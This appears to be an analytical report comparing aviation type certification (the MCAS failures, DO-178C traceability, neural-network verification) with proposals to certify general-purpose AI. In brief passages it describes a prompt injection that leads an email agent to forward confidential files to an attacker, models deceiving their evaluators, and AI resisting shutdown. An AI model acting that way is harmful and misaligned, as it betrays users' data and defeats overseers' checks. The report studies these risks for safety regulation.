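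Boeing did test the pilots' response in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer without simulating the sensor fault that might cause this. A false reading would also have set off a *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about inconsistent airspeed and altitude readings. The pilots in the test therefore had a much simpler problem to diagnose than a crew with a faulty sensor would.

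Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, one angle-of-attack sensor read far higher than the other, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Lion Air crew used the trim switches to counter more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes, though not fully at the end. Boeing had expected pilots to recognize a continuous runaway, but these movements stopped and started again.

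Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. ThePrint reports that it originally worked only at high speeds and could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. According to Indonesian investigators quoted by AirInsight, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much.

The evidence on how well Boeing reassessed the hazard is less consistent. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had tried the revised function in a simulator and that the grade had not changed. But AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Indonesian investigators found Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees of movement possible at low speeds, which they attributed to the low grade. *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a press article reposted on a pilots' forum, quotes the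 same investigators as saying that the FAA could not reassess the change because Boeing had not updated its safety assessment in time.

Engineers use a failure's severity grade to decide how thoroughly to analyse it, but they have to assign the grade before doing that analysis. If they grade a failure too low, they may never do the work that would reveal the mistake. According to the quotation in AirInsight, the "major" grade meant that Boeing did not have to analyse this failure more rigorously.

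Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines, according to the Indonesian findings in The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). AirlineRatings quotes the investigators as saying that, given these assumptions and an incomplete review of the alerts, even the reliance on a single sensor "met all certification requirements". The NTSB said that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clearly directing them to consider multiple alerts. A design could therefore meet the requirements even if the assumptions behind it did not match what pilots would face in the cockpit.

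### When accidents change the list

Aviation can correct some of these errors after an aircraft enters service. US federal regulations require manufacturers to report 13 kinds of failure and malfunction, including fires, engine failures and certain brake failures, normally within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. A fault in one aircraft can therefore alert the FAA to a problem in every aircraft of the same design. Manufacturers don't have to report failures they attribute to improper maintenance or use, so the system depends partly on how they explain what went wrong.

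The FAA can then order changes to existing aircraft through *airworthiness directives*, as it did with the 787 battery. Its review of the 737 MAX, FAA (2022), lists the use of a single sensor, repeated MCAS commands and the amount of stabilizer movement as separate safety issues. These descriptions are much more specific than the "uncommanded MCAS" in Boeing's original assessment, and each can lead to a requirement for the redesign.

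The FAA sometimes also adds requirements for designs it has already certified. In 1996, a fuel tank exploded on TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, killing all 230 people on board. A special regulation that took effect in June 2001 required manufacturers of most large turbine-powered airliners to review their fuel tank systems and develop any changes needed to meet the relevant requirements, generally within 18 months. The rule covered designs that the FAA had certified decades earlier, so the original certification evidence was no longer enough.

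These corrections work only if investigators can trace an accident to a particular feature and the FAA can change aircraft already in service. Before an accident, people have to know where to look for hazards. Engineers can assess the safety of wheel brakes because they broadly agree on what brakes are for. The FAA could write conditions for the 787 battery because Boeing had pointed out that the technology was new. MCAS was easier to overlook because Boeing had designed it as an extension of an existing trim system.

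## Tracing evidence to requirements when a component is learned from data

A safety assessment produces requirements for each aircraft system, and on a modern airliner software implements many of them. The manufacturer must show that the program meets its requirements and contains nothing else that could cause harm. The second is harder to show because nobody writes requirements for code that shouldn't be there. Aviation has an established method for showing both for conventional software, but it assumes that people wrote the program, so it doesn't work for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data.

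### From requirement to line of code

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both the FAA and EASA accept it as the means of compliance for software. Its assurance levels follow the severity grades in the functional hazard assessment. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. The manufacturer needs more evidence for higher levels.

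Suppose an airliner's pilot rests a foot on a brake pedal while landing. If the brakes are already on when the wheels touch the runway, the tyres could burst. Engineers therefore write a system requirement that the brakes stay released until the aircraft is on the ground. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement that the software command zero brake pressure unless the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. A low-level requirement specifies which signals to read, what wheel speed counts as spinning and how often to check. The programmer writes a few lines of code to meet it.

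The team records links in both directions at each step, so an auditor can start from the burst tyres and find the code that prevents them, or start from a line of code and find out why it exists. Some low-level details, such as checking the signals 50 times a second, are derived requirements. The team sends these back to the safety engineers in case they introduce a new hazard.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. With the pedal pressed, they run the program with neither signal present, then with only the weight signal, then with only the wheel-spin signal. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and these three tests do.

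A tool then measures *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code ran during the tests, and identifies the parts that didn't. Suppose a programmer left in a few lines that release the brakes when a maintenance laptop is connected. No requirement mentions a laptop, so no test simulates one, and the tool reports that those lines never ran. The team must find out why. If a test or requirement is missing, the team adds it. Otherwise, it deletes the code or shows that nothing can activate it in flight.

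Coverage analysis can reveal code that no requirement called for, but not missing requirements. It would have helped little with MCAS on the 737 MAX, because Boeing had deliberately specified the function that caused the dangerous movements.

### Where the chain breaks

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights* and adds the results. In a common design, it outputs the total if positive and zero otherwise. The code for this is short, and engineers can trace every line to a requirement to run the network. But the same code can produce excellent or terrible advice, depending on the weights.

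Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. No engineer chooses a weight of 0.37 to meet a particular requirement, and changing that weight may slightly alter the network's answer to almost every input. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because an unwanted behaviour has no separate lines of code that tests could leave unused. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

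SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" that the standards body prepared with its European counterpart EUROCAE, examined whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the FAA, summarized the gap. Unlike conventional software, which engineers design from requirements, a learned model gets its design from data. People can't directly understand that design the way other engineers can understand conventional software, and its details don't trace to functional needs as source code does.

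A manufacturer can still write some requirements for a learned component, such as that a camera system must find the runway. But nobody can specify in pixel values what every runway looks like, so thousands of labelled photographs serve as part of the specification. The FAA accepts this role for data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants data to cover the domain of valid inputs to define the intended behaviour. A mistake in the labels is then a mistake in the specification, and if the test photographs contain the same mistake, the network can learn it and still pass the test.

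### Rebuilding the links

EASA and the standards committee want to replace the missing links with requirements on what goes into the network and what comes out. EASA calls the work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process *learning assurance*. The manufacturer first gives the learned component a bounded function. In the camera system, the component might estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line, while other software decides what to display to the pilot.

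The manufacturer then defines the conditions in which the function must work. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA uses two terms for these conditions. The *operational domain* covers the whole system, and the *operational design domain* covers the learned component in finer detail. Car engineers use the second term for the whole vehicle. If the system must work in visibility of at least five kilometres, the component's domain might specify a range of image contrast. EASA expects the manufacturer to trace the component's conditions to those of the system where possible.

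The manufacturer can then write checkable requirements again. The following ones are for the imagined camera system, with illustrative figures.

| Subject | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Test images come from at least 3,000 separate approaches and include every listed band of distance, sunlight and runway surface | Data report |
| Performance | Estimate is within 5 metres of the true position on at least 99.9% of approaches | Results on images kept out of training |
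| Robustness | Dirt on 2% of the lens changes the estimate by no more than 1 metre | Tests with altered images |
| Limits | System warns the pilot when conditions are outside the domain | Tests with fog, darkness and other excluded conditions |
| Installation | Output on the aircraft's computer matches that of the trained network to within 0.1 metres | Comparison on the same images |

The installation row is there because engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller ones. Once they have shown that the conversion preserves the network's behaviour, they can go back to using DO-178C for the software that runs the network.

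The figure of 3,000 approaches comes from the chance that a network with a 0.1% failure rate would show no failures in testing. If the approaches are independent, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a test with no failures is fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This holds only if the test approaches resemble the ones pilots will fly. A hundred images from one approach also don't count as a hundred independent tests.

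Covering the whole domain is difficult. With ten conditions and five bands for each, there are almost 10 million combinations (5¹⁰), so the manufacturer can test each band but only a small fraction of the combinations. The network may also depend on something that isn't in the list, such as the colour of the grass beside the runway. The completeness claim therefore covers the list of conditions too.

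The FAA has already agreed to this kind of evidence for one simple function. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the two then agreed on a means of compliance. Collins had deliberately chosen a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which presumably let the engineers work out the right answers.

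### Standards still in draft

The committee's draft standard (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324) would make this approach more routine. The August 2025 version covers only supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, and only if training stops before the model enters service. Manufacturers must still perform a functional hazard assessment. If the assessment puts the function above level C, they can't use the standard.

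SAE International and EUROCAE say this ceiling guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The amount of testing required also supports the ceiling. To show by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion trials, a manufacturer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. For conventional software, traceability and coverage provide another kind of evidence, but much of it is missing for a learned component.

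The standard is behind schedule and appears to be unpublished as of early October 2026. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, also gives the end of the year.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic concern, that the draft emphasizes how developers build a model over how the finished model performs. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to provide evidence for each, which is closer to a compliance checklist. But a model can test well despite a poor development process, for instance if test images leaked into the training data, so a regulator would probably want evidence about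 both the process and the performance.

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general specifications on trustworthy AI, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves generative AI for later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

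The agency's non-binding guidance is further ahead. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA counted large language models as a kind of "hybrid" AI but limited the guidance to other kinds of machine learning. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June, and its announcement mentions reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation, but not language models. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the opening chapters, reports that the new issue includes them. By this account, a manufacturer could use an off-the-shelf language model under strict limits on how critical its function is, but nobody could certify artificial general intelligence. If that is accurate, EASA is considering language models only as components with a stated job, not for every possible use.

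### A network with a checkable job

Collision avoidance suits a learned component unusually well because its function is narrow and engineers already have the answers it should give. The ACAS X family uses precalculated tables to advise a manoeuvre when two aircraft get too close. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. Its tables take up around two gigabytes, which Werner and colleagues note is difficult to store on certified aircraft computers. Neural networks can approximate the same tables in a few megabytes, but some of their answers differ from the tables'.

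*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested 45 experimental ACAS Xu networks for certain safety properties. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

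Each network has 300 neurons in its hidden layers and about 13,000 weights. No one can trace individual weights to requirements, but one can reason about all of them together. The researchers expressed the network as equations, then added limits on the inputs and a statement that the network violates a given property. Their program searched for inputs that satisfied all of these conditions. Any it found were a counterexample. If it could show that none existed, the property held for every input within the limits, which no number of tests could establish. The search is difficult because each neuron can be either zero or positive, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The program's main advance was to avoid examining most of them.

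| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| For a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
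| For an intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| For a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| For a distant intruder, the advice is "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 1 for each version | Both proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
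| With large vertical separation and previous advice to turn weakly left, the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| For a nearby intruder, the advice is a strong left turn even if it was previously a weak right turn | 1 | Proved |

These results tie evidence about a learned component to requirements. Each proof addresses a named property, and each counterexample gives engineers a specific situation to investigate, where they may find that the network is wrong or that the property was too strict. Katz and colleagues also proved some of the most important properties, including that the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches from straight ahead within the stated limits.

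Ten properties are still not a complete specification, but engineers can compare the ACAS Xu network with the original table, entry by entry. Most learned systems have no such table. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, called a Safety Net, that reduces the memory needed while ensuring that the system gives the correct answers. One way to do this is to keep the parts of the table where the network is wrong or unproven. Engineers still have to determine whether the table itself gives good advice, as they did before they used a neural network.

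An authority would also want evidence beyond proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality, because formal proof, monitoring in operation and limits on the design each address only some certification objectives. Since a wrong turn could lead to a mid-air collision, the hazard assessment might well put this function above level C, in which case the draft standard would exclude one of the best-understood neural networks in aviation.

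### Unspecified behaviour

Because detailed standards don't fit every new technology, a working group that included NASA researchers tried to identify what any means of compliance should establish. It proposed three "overarching properties". *Intent* means, in NASA's wording, that the defined behaviour is "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior". *Correctness* means that the product does what that definition says in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that parts of the product that the definition doesn't require have no unacceptable effects. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a 2019 NASA memorandum, Holloway says that his explanation of them is not official guidance. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a later paper on common misconceptions, nevertheless recommends the properties as a framework for evaluating new means of compliance. It rejects the objections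 that they are too abstract or apply only to aviation.

For the brake software, innocuity is mostly about surplus code. The team uses coverage to find the lines for the maintenance laptop, then deletes them, shows they are harmless or makes sure they can't run. For ACAS Xu, it is hard to say which weights are surplus, but engineers can limit what the network does. A simple check can reject inputs outside the domain, and the network has only five possible outputs, so the worst it can do is give the wrong one.

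A general-purpose language model is very different. For the airline that uses one to summarize maintenance notes, the defined behaviour is a small part of what the model can do, since it may also be able to write malicious software, give medical advice or argue that a crack isn't worth reporting. Innocuity would require the airline to show that none of this has an unacceptable effect in its application. The options are the same as for surplus code, but each is harder to use:

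- The airline could try to remove the unwanted abilities through further training. But they have no separate lines to delete, and it would need tests to tell whether an ability had gone or the model had merely become less likely to display it.
- It could try to show that they are harmless. For that it would need to know what they are, and there is no coverage tool that lists them.
- It could prevent the model from using them, by giving it no internet access and sending its output only to a mechanic. This is probably the most practical option, and it would rule out many serious harms.

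Even then, the output is text, which is much harder to limit than a choice of five advisories. A language model builds text from *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ sequences of 200 tokens. Most are nonsense, and a filter could block some of the rest, but a fluent summary that leaves out a crack looks much like one for an aircraft without one. A faster version of the ACAS Xu program wouldn't solve this, because engineers can define "straight ahead and approaching" with limits on a few numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for "leaves out something important".

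The airline at least knows who will read the summaries, so it can work out which omissions matter. To show innocuity for the model alone, its developer would have to rule out unacceptable effects in products that other companies haven't designed yet.

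## Why general-purpose AI has no complete list of requirements

An airline that uses a language model for one job can limit the harm from the model's other abilities. A regulator approving the model itself has no single job to work from, so it needs requirements that cover whatever people may do with the model. Cole Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, made the most complete attempt to show how such approval could work. In *Certified Safe*, he adapts the FAA's procedure for an imagined "Federal AI Administration" and acknowledges where the adapted procedure might fail.

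### Copying the type certificate

The process covers only models that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that no model had reached when Salvador wrote in August 2024. The developer needs permission to start training. It must describe the model and its security measures, and predict what the model will be able to do at several points during training. Inspectors compare these predictions with test results, and can pause training if the model is much more capable than expected.

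Most of the documents have a counterpart in aviation.

| Aircraft certification | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|
| Certification basis | Line-by-line requirements for deploying the model, written mainly by the regulator |
| Certification plan | The developer's tests, schedules and procedures for meeting each requirement |
| Special condition | An extra requirement for an ability or design feature that the general code does not cover |
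| Advisory circular (FAA guidance on showing compliance) | Guidance on testing the requirements that most models share |
| Type certificate | A "model deployment card", which states how the developer may deploy the model and rules out any other deployment |
| Instructions for continued airworthiness | Instructions for repeat tests, incident reports and inspections after release |

Salvador expects a federal code to set the common requirements and vary them by type of deployment. For example, a model used only by a laboratory's own staff might face fewer requirements on social bias than a public chat service.

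The regulator would then add special conditions. In Salvador's example, tests during training suggest that a model will be able to use the internet by itself. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that specifies which pages automated visitors may open. The regulator might require the model to obey these files reliably, and the developer would have to design new experiments to show that it does.

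A requirement that a model obey robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages of a website they may not open, would fit well in a compliance checklist. Testers could build 1,000 websites, ask the model for information that appears only on a forbidden page, and count how often it opens the page. But the requirement covers only a small part of what can go wrong online. A model could obey every robots.txt file and still pay a fraudulent invoice or publish a customer's address. As with special conditions for aircraft, somebody also has to notice a new ability before anyone can write a requirement for it.

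After training, the developer carries out the plan. The tests must try to draw out the model's worst behaviour, using techniques that will be available to real users. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests. Salvador suggests that the regulator choose this sample without telling the developer. If the model seems to fail a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model or ask to deploy it more narrowly.

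He advises against changing the model where possible, because after any change the developer would have to repeat a large, representative sample of all the earlier tests. Aircraft engineers can usually tell which evidence a design change affects, but after another round of training, nobody can say with similar confidence which of a model's behaviours have stayed the same.

### Three tests for a requirement

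Salvador wants each requirement to be demonstrable and specific, and the whole list to be comprehensive.

A requirement is *demonstrable* if a test exists, or soon will, that rarely fails a model that complies and rarely passes one that doesn't. Showing that a model meets every requirement gets harder as the list grows. Suppose there are 100 requirements, and each test passes a compliant model 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, a model that meets all 100 has only a 37% chance of passing every test (0.99¹⁰⁰). The regulator could let developers repeat the tests they fail, but this would also give an unsafe model more chances to pass.

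A *specific* requirement is as quantitative and direct as possible. For a public chat service, Salvador suggests a limit on the rate of harmful answers to a standard set of questions about social bias. Such requirements may soon become outdated. Salvador finds that models master almost every benchmark within a few years, after which the benchmark no longer measures anything useful.

The list is *comprehensive* if meeting every requirement is enough by itself to give high confidence that the model is ready to deploy. To support this completeness claim, the regulator would use *threat modelling*, listing the ways a system could cause harm and then writing requirements to prevent them. Salvador also proposes that the regulator invite public comments, consult other agencies and commission studies of new risks.

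He warns that highly specific requirements can miss something important while giving "an illusion of safety assurance". His history of drug regulation includes an example. In 1937, an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. It had passed every test on the company's list, and more precise tests of its flavour would not have revealed the danger.

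### Why the list might fail

Salvador thinks that specifying the certification basis may be "the most threatening of all challenges" to approving AI before release. He doubts whether threat modelling can find all the threats. He is less worried about the length of the list of requirements, since the FAA already applies thousands of detailed conditions to large airliners.

One reason is that people have little experience with general-purpose AI. Aviation rules require an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated, and the need is obvious because everyone understands what happens when nobody is flying the aircraft. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have also had decades of experiments and accidents to learn from. The most capable AI models are only a few years old, so some of their harms may be discovered only when they happen.

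Regulators may also assume that the worst harm so far is about the worst that can happen. Salvador calls this the "Lucretius problem", citing Daniel Carpenter, who has written a book on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell, who raised the problem for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). US drug law developed in reaction to disasters. Companies did not have to submit evidence that new drugs were safe until after the 1937 poisonings, and Congress did not require clinical trials of safety and effectiveness until after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

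Aviation also changes its rules after accidents, but the assumption is less dangerous there. Most of the people a crash can kill are on board, so past crashes are a fair guide to how bad the next one could be. A single AI model may take part in millions of conversations at once, and there is no known comparable limit on the harm it could cause.

Perhaps the most pressing reason, according to Salvador, is that threats may interact or be too numerous for a finite list. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how complex systems often fail because parts that each work as specified interact in unexpected ways. Its examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes.

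An AI agent that handles email could fail in the same way. Suppose it reads messages accurately, sends them reliably, and has passed a separate test of each ability. An attacker then sends it a message with hidden instructions, and it forwards confidential files to the attacker. A list of 50 separate threats has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, but someone has to identify the harmful ones.

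Salvador concludes that specifying the basis is unlikely to succeed without significant further research, but he also says that none of the challenges to his scheme seems insurmountable. Both could be true if the research succeeds, though he leaves open whether threat modelling could guarantee safety even with enough resources. His optimism is therefore more convincing about the inspections and paperwork than about the list of requirements.

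Carpenter and Ezell question approval regulation for AI more broadly. In a passage that Salvador quotes, they contrast AI with "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which such regulation works. For example, the FDA may be able to estimate from past data how likely a drug is to cause heart problems. For commercial rockets, the FAA limits expected casualties to 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. AI developers have no comparable record for calculating these risks, and tests may not be an adequate substitute, since language models have deceived their evaluators in experiments that Salvador cites.

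Carpenter and Ezell also point out that approval regulation gives companies a reason to do more testing, because a regulator will probably demand more evidence than a company would collect for its own decision. The extra testing may reveal hazards that nobody had listed, so an approval process with an incomplete list could still make models safer, as long as nobody treats approval as proof that the list was complete.

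### Inputs, functions, hazards and requirements

People who say that nobody can write a complete list for general-purpose AI may mean a list of its inputs, functions, hazards or requirements, and the difficulties differ for each.

The difficulty with general-purpose AI is in reasoning from tested inputs to untested ones, not just in the huge number of possible inputs. Aircraft also meet endless combinations of weight, temperature and wind, but engineers can test just a few of them because they understand the physics well enough to know that a take-off at 21°C will be much like those at 20°C and 22°C. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that showing very low failure rates requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, as well as testing, and they consider this infeasible for current AI.

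Statistics can help if somebody defines the range of inputs. In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), an authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and a range of disturbances, and the developer uses statistical tools to check that its system stays within the limit. The paper applies this to an automatic emergency braking system for cars but leaves general-purpose models as an open problem. Engineers can define the disturbances a braking system should tolerate, but people bring almost anything to a chat assistant. Some of them search for inputs that will make it misbehave, and a random sample of ordinary conversations is weak evidence about what they will find.

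Two recent papers in the theory of computation are relevant to the question but may not settle it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that no single procedure can reach the correct verdict on every system in a very broad class. Such a procedure could also determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which mathematicians have proved impossible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that every certification method fails to certify some safe agent.

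But theorems this general also apply to ordinary software, which aviation authorities have accepted for decades. An authority doesn't have to judge every possible program, and it can refuse to certify one it doesn't understand. *The Ineliminable Anchor* treats procedures that can abstain, or that cover only a restricted class of systems, as a different case. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* accepts that someone could in principle prove a single agent safe. Neither theorem rules out a complete list for one particular model.

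The missing list of functions is a more serious obstacle, because a functional hazard assessment starts from that list. Wheel brakes have only a few functions, and people agree on what they are. But suppose a developer lists "answers questions" as a function of its model. Engineers can't assign a single severity to its failure, because a wrong answer about a film might waste an evening, while a wrong answer about a drug dose could kill someone. They could split the function into narrower ones until each failure has a clear severity, but there is no obvious point at which to stop.

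A model can also gain functions after training. Salvador mentions "chain of thought" prompting, in which users get a model to write out its reasoning step by step. When researchers introduced this technique, it immediately improved the abilities of all sufficiently capable models, although the models had not changed. So even a list of requirements that was complete on the day of certification could soon be out of date.

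His deployment categories only partly replace the missing functions. A category such as "open to the public through a website" specifies who can use the model, but not what they will use it for. An aircraft category can be much more informative. If an aircraft's certificate restricts it to crop spraying, engineers know roughly where it will fly and what it will carry.

*CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying healthcare robots and similar autonomous systems, shows how much easier the problem is when somebody chooses the system's functions. The certifier evaluates a system on described tasks, and each description must identify what is critical to safety and what evidence would demonstrate success. A robot in a hospital can encounter endless situations, so nobody can list all the inputs. But the certificate covers a finite list of tasks, and engineers can ask how each one might go wrong.

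Hazards depend on what a system does and how it does it, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, so they are much harder to list without a list of its functions. Aviation's lists of hazards aren't complete either. Boeing underestimated how the 787's battery could fail, but its engineers knew that the aircraft had a battery and what it was for, so they at least knew to analyze its failures. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that people will use it to check drug doses. Bloomfield and Rushby call for new methods of hazard analysis suited to AI.

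A single requirement can protect against many hazards, including some that nobody has identified. For example, the steel enclosure around the redesigned 787 battery was meant to protect the aircraft from a battery fire, whatever its cause. Similarly, a regulator could require an AI agent to use only approved tools, which would block dangerous tools that nobody had thought of. An airline that wants summaries of maintenance notes would lose little from this restriction. But customers buy a general-purpose assistant partly because it can do things that nobody planned, so restrictions that make its list of requirements easier to complete also make it less general.

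Some recent work tries to avoid the problem by asking for a different kind of completeness. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) accepts that aviation's traceability doesn't transfer to AI systems, but thinks it can transfer to the documents that govern them, such as a *system prompt* (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Zietsman wants each document to define success, state how people will verify the outputs, and specify when its authority expires.

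An auditor could check for these parts, because a document doesn't change from one run to the next. This check might well catch careless instructions. But a document can have every part and still overlook a hazard, and the model may not follow the document. Zietsman is also promoting his own framework for assessing such documents.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that critics overstate the difficulty of certifying AI, since leading developers already produce evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records. This is a good reply to the claim that certification would have to start from nothing. But it shows only that some evidence exists, and without a list of requirements, nobody can easily tell what evidence is missing.

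### Can regulators list only the severe outcomes?

A regulator could start from the few disasters it most wants to prevent and leave the less serious harms to other laws. There may be countless ways for a model to help with a biological attack, but they all lead to the same outcome.

The list of outcomes can be very short. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies two classes of risk as inherent to advanced general-purpose AI and absent from narrow AI. One is loss of control, for example over a system that resists being shut down. The other is a significant increase in people's ability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks under eight headings, including loss of control, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, unreliability, and effects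 on the labour market. Published classifications differ, but a regulator could choose one and list its priorities on a single page.

Aviation regulators also care most about a few outcomes, such as the loss of an aircraft, but engineers can work out which failures lead to them by going through the aircraft's functions. "Helps someone make a biological weapon" is like the top of a fault tree with nothing below it, because the AI developer knows what to prevent but not how it might happen.

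A developer doesn't need to list every route to a disaster if all of them require an ability that the model lacks. A model that understands almost no biology is unlikely to be much help in making a virus, whatever the user asks. This argument gets weaker as models improve. Once a model has the necessary knowledge, the developer must rely on safeguards, such as training it to refuse. The list of routes then matters again, because the developer has to consider the different ways people could get around those safeguards.

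A short list of disasters also leaves out harms that are small individually but large in total. A model that gives slightly wrong medical advice to ten million people could do more harm than many of the accidents that aviation rules are meant to prevent. A regulator may reasonably leave such harms to application-specific rules, but a certificate based on the short list would provide no assurance about them.

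### Starting with principles

Another reply is that regulators don't need a detailed list at the beginning. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains the choice between rules and principles with an example from driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a *rule*. Drivers know the limit in advance, and a camera can check whether they obey it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a *principle*. It adapts to fog and ice, but somebody has to judge each case. For AI, a principle might be that systems should be "safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

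Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles. Regulators would closely monitor how developers follow them, perhaps with some staff based permanently in the developers' offices, and would urgently build expertise. They could introduce more rules as good practices emerge. Some requirements, such as what information developers must report, could be rules from the start. Requirements for preventing misuse should stay more abstract, because the best techniques are likely to change.

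Salvador draws on this work and thinks early versions of his certification basis might also rely more on principles, which would avoid giving precise requirements more authority than they deserve. This concern has some historical support. Buhl and colleagues report that critics questioned rule-based safety assurance after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, because it did not encourage developers to assess their systems' safety comprehensively.

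But principles still require someone to defend a claim of completeness. Instead of the regulator defending its list of rules as sufficient, the developer has to argue that it has done enough, and the regulator has to decide whether to believe it. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption is plausible, since it is usually easier to find mistakes in a plan than to write one, but omissions are an exception. To notice that a safety plan ignores an important hazard, a reviewer may need to know almost as much as the people who wrote it.

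Principles also might not gradually turn into rules, because regulators would have to learn faster than the technology changes. Regulation in two older fields has moved in the opposite direction. Schuett and colleagues note that US nuclear regulation became more principle-based over time, and the FAA made a similar change for small aeroplanes in 2016. The FAA could rely on industry standards for the testable details, but AI regulators would be starting before most such standards exist.

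Later proposals keep the staged approach. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies would first notify the government of their largest planned training runs. As the risks grew, they would have to submit a risk assessment beforehand, and might eventually need approval, as they do for a rocket launch. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a legal analysis that discusses the comparison with the FAA, argues that an approval scheme could leave flexible rule-making to government agencies. More time and flexibility would help a regulator improve its list but not determine when the list was long enough.

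### Licensing people

Authorities already license people without listing everything they might do. A driving examiner watches a candidate on a few roads for less than an hour, and the licence covers almost every road in the country for years. If a short test is enough to license people, perhaps a general-purpose model doesn't need a complete list of requirements either.

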